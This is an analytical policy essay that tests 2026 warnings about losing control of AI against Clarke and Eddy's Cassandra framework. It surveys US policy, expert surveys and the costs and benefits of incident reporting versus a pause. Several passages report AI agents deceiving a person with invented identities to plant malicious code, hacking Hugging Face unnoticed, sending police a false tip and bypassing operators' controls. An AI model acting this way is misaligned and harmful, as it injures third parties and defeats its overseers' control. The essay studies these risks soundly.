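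Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, said afterwards that without a law, a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when – not if". The tests do not support such a strong claim, because planning an attack is only part of carrying one out.

### Warnings of military upheaval

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee about five problems that AGI could create for national security. One was a "wonder weapon" that would give a country a sudden and decisive military advantage. Another was a slower shift in the balance of power, for example because one country's economy grew much faster than its rivals'. He also listed non-experts gaining the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while countries race to develop AGI first.

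The last of these dangers could arise without AGI. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may consider attacking first, even if that belief is wrong. Mitre's testimony was strategic warning in the sense used earlier, because he described kinds of danger without forecasting which would happen or when.

### Warnings of mass unemployment

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Sanders warned in his December speech that many millions of jobs could disappear, although he considered this less important than the danger to humanity's survival.

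Officials can track this harm as it develops because governments already publish monthly unemployment figures. But they cannot tell from those figures alone how much of a rise AI has caused, and a government that waited for the figures would have less time to retrain workers or change its welfare system.

### What national security practitioners believe

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

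| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems exist? | 63% said by 2032, and 80% by 2035 |
| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and 87% said at least 10% |
| How likely is a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050? | One in four said at least 10% |
| Which threats to the United States are greatest? | 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three |
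| Is the risk of catastrophe acceptable? | 61% of those who answered put it at or above the highest level they would accept |

A quarter of the respondents put the chance of humans losing control of AI below 15%, and another quarter put it above 75%. Many must think that AI could operate outside human control without causing a catastrophe, because they gave lower odds of a catastrophe by 2050 than of losing control, even though the catastrophe question allowed about 14 more years.

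On military matters, they were most worried that AI would make decisions too fast for commanders to keep up. They also had little confidence that government institutions were ready. They considered slow responses the biggest weakness in defending against AI threats, and thought the government lacked an independent capacity to test AI systems.

The survey is useful because its respondents include the kind of officials who receive warnings, but they are not a random sample. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and officials who have done so may worry more than others. The Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for the survey, has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the answers do not reflect most of the summer's incidents.

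### What the Trump administration has done

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In May 2026 Trump planned to sign an order that would have asked companies to submit new models for government review before releasing them. He called it off hours before the ceremony, saying he feared it would hamper private companies. In early June he signed an order with a shorter review, under which companies can choose to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before its release. The order also set up a federal clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Easterly welcomed the order as a first step but warned that a voluntary scheme could not guarantee a review when a company was in the greatest hurry to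 release a model.

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to create internal teams to monitor what their systems can do, work with outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also ordered government agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed.

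On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The Hindustan Times reports that the force's charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services, as well as biological threats. Its members include the vice-president and the defence secretary. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser in 2001, takes part from outside government. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The subjects reported so far do not include unemployment.

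The charter also asks whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Clayton said on 17 October that incident reporting was a central priority, and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. A duty to report would give the government information it now receives only if a company, a victim or a journalist comes forward.

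Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and published dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said the government had assessed that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and has announced how it will stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. |
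| 31 January 2027 | The companies have minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. |
| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump, if the 120 days run from 4 October. |

### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument is that the United States must stay ahead. When he announced the force, he said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which he said many people consider bigger than the Industrial Revolution (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The television commentator Bill O'Reilly said in December that Trump believes China would turn AI into a weapon and dominate the world if it got there first (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). This is O'Reilly's interpretation,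 not a statement by the president.

Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but the two men disagree about how much safety work the United States can do without losing its lead. Easterly argues that carelessly releasing a powerful model gives rivals the same tool, so safeguards can protect the American lead as well as slow development.

The administration's other reason is the burden of regulation. Clayton wants companies to keep the government informed, but said the government should not be "holding people back from making these developments". On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also coordinate action against foreign states and criminals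 who misuse AI.

Trump has sometimes rejected the warnings more bluntly. In mid-September he said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Four days after her article appeared, Trump signed the accord with the companies.

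Most Americans appear to want their government to do more about AI. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

### Congress and the states

Members of both parties responded to Coxon's warning with proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill that would require developers to build in a switch so that a person could shut a system down. Moran also wanted cautious policymaking that let AI flourish. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. The idea had wide support, although some members feared it would take work from existing committees.

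The Republican leaders of the House showed no sign of urgency. They had scheduled a vote on a data centre bill and only four more days of work before the November elections. Some Democrats doubted the warning too. The most senior Democrat on one committee told Solender they thought Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the new year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Casar wanted the worried employees to speak to the public directly. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill then, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National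 Emergency'*, but Trump could still veto it. Hassan, who is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI.

In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law that December. The Trump administration opposes having AI rules that vary by state, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. A new task force in the department has since taken over the group's work.

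### Britain and the European Union

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where more than two dozen governments, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation. In July 2024 the British government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has since relied mainly on the institute. Shortly before Sanders spoke, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools were much closer to developing without human involvement.

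The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks named in the Act's preamble include systems that people cannot control as they intend. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules, which also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

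## Do the warnings about artificial general intelligence fit the pattern?

Nobody can yet confirm that the warnings about AI are accurate, but officials' actions since 2023 can show whether governments are dismissing them.

### Easterly's comparison with the summer of 2001

Jen Easterly worked in counter-terrorism before she led the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. In August 2026 she compared the warnings about AI with those before the attacks of September 2001, in an essay that the Oman Observer published as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She wrote that in 2001 the government had the clues, including the Phoenix memo, but nobody put them together into a case strong enough to make leaders act.

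Easterly saw the incidents of summer 2026 in the same way. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in their attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. Neither incident did serious harm, which Easterly thinks makes them easy to dismiss.

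She proposed a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those emerging in China, and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind them might be. Each week they would send one White House official a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. That official would have the power to order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

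The proposal would correct a weakness of August 2001, when nobody considered Moussaoui, the Phoenix memo and the search for Mihdhar together. Easterly says the council needs no new agency or law, so it would also cost little.

The comparison is weaker as evidence that a disaster is coming. By the summer of 2001 al-Qaeda had already bombed two embassies and a warship, while no AI system had done comparable harm by August 2026. Easterly's other examples, the *Challenger* explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima, are all disasters that happened, and she does not mention cases like the swine flu campaign of 1976. She accepts that some warnings don't deserve drastic action, and says her plan does not require anyone to think a catastrophe is likely.

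Events in November 2026 showed the kind of noise such a council would face. Within about a week, flights across the United States stopped for hours, Microsoft's email failed, and a software fault disrupted JPMorgan's banking services. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed technology contact's theory that AI had overrun older systems. But Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026) reports that the transport secretary had already ruled out the aviation agency's AI planning tool as the cause, and that the flight stoppage began with a router upgrade in Arkansas. Microsoft and JPMorgan also gave ordinary explanations for their failures. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), officials had publicly tied only one recent outage to AI. That outage affected an internal system at the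 National Security Agency (NSA), which was patching a flaw found with AI's help.

A council looking for the most dangerous plausible scenario that week would probably have started with AI, so the council's written evidence against each scenario would matter as much as the scenarios.

### Clarke and Eddy on Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2017, Clarke and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky as their possible Cassandra on AI. Yudkowsky had spent his career on the problem of making a superintelligent machine safe, and thought humanity would probably fail to solve it. He told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody could know which. He also thought it would be too late to add safeguards once an AI could broadly rewrite itself. He and his supporters therefore did not consider it cautious to wait and see, and Clarke and Eddy classed waiting as satisficing. They asked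 whether he was a modern Cassandra but did not answer.

The reviewer Bayesian Investor thought they had described the warner's concerns fairly well but exaggerated how many experts shared them. They had written that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years, but the reviewer replied that fewer than half did. The mistake affects their checklist, because a warner whom nearly every expert supports cannot be defying an erroneous consensus.

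The AI warnings most resemble the earlier cases in that the threat has no precedent. People have never shared the world with machines more capable than themselves, so there is no base rate for judging the warnings. Chorev and Predd (2025) make the related argument in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 2001 attacks, the Arab uprisings and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these might take. They want leaders to prepare for AGI whether or not those leaders expect it soon.

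### Reasons to doubt the analogy

The AI warnings have not yet come true, so nobody can call them accurate in the sense used earlier, and some never will if the danger is smaller than the warners think. Such warnings are also old. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) points out that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. A sceptic could compare such forecasters to the worriers who visited the Foreign Office every year, although Turing gave no date, so his prediction has not yet been proved wrong.

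Experts disagree too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and the bigger danger is a few companies controlling AI, according to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. In the same programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, said the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance that AI "kills us all" at roughly 10%. Scher was summarising the survey from memory and is not neutral. If his figure is right, most researchers think extinction is unlikely, but many do not think the risk is negligible.

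Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech is one of the firmest sceptics among security scholars. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that machines can process data and act quickly, but that people still have to supply the goals, values and judgement that guide a war. He also finds contradictions in popular accounts, citing one book that predicts both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. He suspects the motives behind the warnings, because rules on AI could handicap the big companies' smaller rivals, and defence contractors gain from fear of China.

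Lindsay's argument applies mainly to predictions of a superintelligent takeover, and much less to warnings about intrusions or AI-assisted weapons. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking, a higher standard than the usual definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without meeting that standard. He was also writing in November 2025, before the summer's incidents. Sceptics' more direct reply to the intrusions is that people had switched off some of the safeguards for the tests.

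Many of the people giving these warnings also profit from the danger they describe. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, all called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the next month. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks talk of extinction is convenient for them while opposition grows to data centres and AI in schools. But Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in Carson (2026), *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, that Congress has less excuse to wait now that the warnings come from inside the companies.

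Van Heerden gained nothing from the levees and Gramlich nothing from subprime loans, but Markopolos worked for a competitor of Madoff's and Burry had bet on the crash, so the contrast with earlier cases is not complete. It helps to ask what each warner loses by speaking. Coxon gave up his shares. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let a judge block a dangerous model, possibly one of its own. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would also override some state laws and let only one federal department go to court, which would suit the companies.

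The executives also differ from every earlier warner because they are building the thing they warn about, whereas van Heerden, for example, could not stop a hurricane. The day after the extinction statement of 2023, Easterly told an audience that if the signatories believed it, they should act on it. VOA quotes her as saying, "Think about what you can do to slow this down." The executives answer that a company that stops alone only lets its rivals take the lead. That may be true, but it makes their conduct weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's.

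### The warnings as a warning-response gap

Governments have also heard these warnings, unlike the one in the Phoenix memo. That suggests a third reading, in which officials have received the warnings but not acted enough on them. This reading can be tested against the six stages a warning passes through.

Officials still depend on the companies to collect the evidence, and the companies miss things. OpenAI apparently learned what its agents had done only about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July 2026, and the company did not notice until late September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes that case and the government's effort to recognise such events. In October three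 federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also asked for reports of near misses.

The warnings have easily reached senior levels of government. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force reports to the president. A review by the House Intelligence Committee, published 25 years after the 2001 attacks, lists advancing AI among the country's "Black Swan" risks, according to CBN News' *25 Years After 9/11, New 'Black Swan' Threats Test America's Defenses*. In one exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

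Whether officials believe the warnings is harder to judge. Trump spoke of a conspiracy in September and signed an accord with the companies two weeks later. Decisions have come more slowly. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar, has rejected a pause because other countries would carry on, and says existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with AI's harms (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

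Carrying out any decision will also be difficult. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump took office, by Mother Jones' count, and the administration proposed cutting its programmes by another $700 million.

So the warnings have mostly stalled at the stage where officials decide what to do. But calling this a "warning-response gap" implies that a stronger response was justified, and a president who has weighed a pause and rejected it may simply have judged differently. In the Rwandan case, UN officials could defend refusing a risky raid, but not refusing to take steps that would have told them more. The same comparison is useful here, and making it requires some estimate of how seriously to take the warning.

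### Scoring the warnings on the Cassandra coefficient

Scientists, employees and executives have warned that humans will lose control of AI. Suppose two people who know the same facts score this warning with Clarke and Eddy's checklist. One is worried by the warning and the other doubts it. Where the table has two marks, the first is the worried scorer's.

| Part | Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
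| The warning | Response availability | High or medium | A pause may fail unless China joins it. |
| | Initial occurrence syndrome | High | Nothing like it has happened. |
| | Erroneous consensus | Low | Experts are split, so there is no consensus. |
| | Magnitude overload | High | The harm described is extinction. |
| | Outlandishness | High | It resembles science fiction. |
| | Invisible obvious | Low | People discuss it constantly. |
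| The decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility | Medium | One force coordinates policy, but committees in Congress compete for the subject. |
| | Agenda inertia | High | Staying ahead of China comes first. |
| | Complexity mismatch | Medium | Clayton has no technology background but can consult scientists. |
| | Ideological response rejection | High or low | Leaders dislike regulation, or have weighed its cost. |
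| | Profiles in cowardice | Low | Dozens of members of Congress have asked for action. |
| | Satisficing | High or low | The voluntary accord is too little, or proportionate. |
| | Inability to discern the unusual | High or low | Leaders have misjudged the warning, or judged it correctly. |
| The warner | Proven technical expert | High | Hinton and Bengio are among the warners. |
| | Data-driven | Medium or low | The intrusions are data, but extinction is an inference. |
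| | Off-putting personality | Medium | Yudkowsky divides people, but presidents receive the executives. |
| | Orthogonal thinker | Low | Many in the field share the worry. |
| | Questioner | High | The warners doubt their own industry's plans. |
| | Sense of personal responsibility | High or medium | Coxon resigned, but the executives are still building. |
| | High anxiety | High | Some expect to die. |
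| The critics | Scientific reticence | High or low | Critics want too much proof, or the normal amount. |
| | Personal or professional investment | High or low | Critics have money at stake, or no more than the warners. |
| | Non-expert rejection | Medium | Trump is not an expert, but LeCun is. |
| | "Now is not the time" fallacy | High or low | Waiting is a mistake, or sensible. |

The scorers agree on 15 of the 24 criteria. On the other nine, the worried scorer gives the higher mark. If a high mark is worth two points and a medium mark one, the worried scorer's total is 35 out of 48 and the doubtful scorer's is 20. Peterson and Weiss differed in the same direction when they scored the threat of cyberattacks on power stations.

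The two scorers disagree on three of the four criteria about critics, as expected given that the checklist is circular. The criteria they agree on mostly describe how strange and how large the danger is, and those descriptions would be the same if the warning were false. The only evidence they agree on that bears on whether the warning is true is the warners' expertise, and LeCun is an expert too. The checklist therefore gives the government a reason to investigate, but it cannot reduce the scorers' disagreement.

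### Reporting incidents compared with pausing

The earlier rule, that the probability times the loss averted should exceed the cost, gives different answers for a law requiring companies to report incidents and a one-year pause in training the most powerful models. *Cassandra Syndrome framework*, a blog post on Clarke and Eddy's book, lists surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention as the possible responses to a warning. Reporting is surveillance, and a pause is an attempt at prevention.

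Suppose, using invented figures, that the catastrophe would do 10 trillion dollars of damage. Reporting would avert 1% of that by revealing some failures early, and would cost 1 billion dollars over the whole period. The pause would avert 20% of the damage but cost 500 billion dollars.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected saving from reporting | Expected saving from the pause |
|---|---|---|
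| 2% | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion | $600 billion |

Reporting is worth its cost in every row, but the pause is worth its cost only in the last. On these figures, reporting is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, and the pause is worthwhile if it is above 25%. Someone who thinks the probability is 2% and someone who thinks it is 30% will therefore disagree about the pause, but both should support reporting. Even Lindsay, who thinks the probability is close to zero, could support reporting if it prevented $1 billion of ordinary damage from AI agents hacking companies.

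The figures for the pause are much less certain. If the harm is extinction, the loss is far more than 10 trillion dollars, and the pause could be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were a fraction of 1%. But if China carried on, a pause might avert nothing, or even increase the danger by putting a less careful developer ahead. Clayton makes this kind of objection, and if he is right, stopping alone would not be justified however likely the harm. The disagreement about a pause is therefore partly about what other countries would do, and better estimates of the danger will not settle it.

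Reporting may also lead companies that fear lawsuits to look less hard for incidents, because, as Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor may learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Somebody in government has to read the reports, and the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI has about 10 million dollars a year, compared with about 88 million for its British counterpart, according to CNAS. If Yudkowsky is right that the decisive failure may come before anybody can react, a record of smaller failures would help little, though it might still show which safeguards fail repeatedly.

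Many people who disagree about a pause already agree about reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton told an interviewer the administration was considering a legal duty to report. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who also wants AI to flourish, introduced a reporting bill in June 2026, and Anthropic's draft contains a similar duty. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a nonbinding request from House Democrats for five companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

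### What to look for by the end of 2027

A year without a catastrophe will be only weak evidence that the warnings are wrong. If Hinton is right and the chance of extinction is about 15% over thirty years, spread evenly, the chance in any one year is about 0.5%. Humanity would almost certainly survive 2027.

Amodei's warning is easier to check. ABC News reports that on 12 September 2026 he said a swarm of AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if the industry did not work harder on safeguards. If agents cause widespread disruption by September 2027 without anyone instructing them to, the people who compared 2026 with 2001 will have strong evidence. If nothing happens, Amodei can say that the safeguards worked, another instance of Handel's paradox. Investigators could partly test that claim by examining companies that did not slow down and counting how many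 attempted break-ins the new safeguards stopped.

Anthropic's draft bill provides a possible measure of serious harm, as it covers foreseeable risks of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Baker Botts found that no incident the leading companies had disclosed by November 2026 had reached that level. An incident of that size would support the warnings about losing control if an AI system had acted without instructions, but only the warnings about misuse if criminals had directed it.

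Smaller incidents may be more informative, provided that companies report them the same way each year. As models improve, the warnings would gain support if AI agents bypassed their operators' controls more often per test with safeguards switched on, or stayed undetected for longer, while the sceptics would gain support if such incidents became rarer. A rise in the total number would mean little, because a new reporting duty would uncover incidents that companies used to keep private.

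Whether governments are dismissing the warnings will be clearer sooner, perhaps as early as the Super Intelligence Force's report in February. If another serious intrusion occurs and there is still no federal duty to report by the end of the year, officials will have refused a measure that even many doubters accept, and the comparison with earlier failures will be hard to avoid. If Congress and Trump create that duty, the claim that they are dismissing the warnings will be much weaker, even if they never agree to a pause. A failed bill would not necessarily show dismissal, because a minority in the Senate could block a measure that most of the government supports. Most bills need 60 votes there, and Democrats will have 56 seats by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
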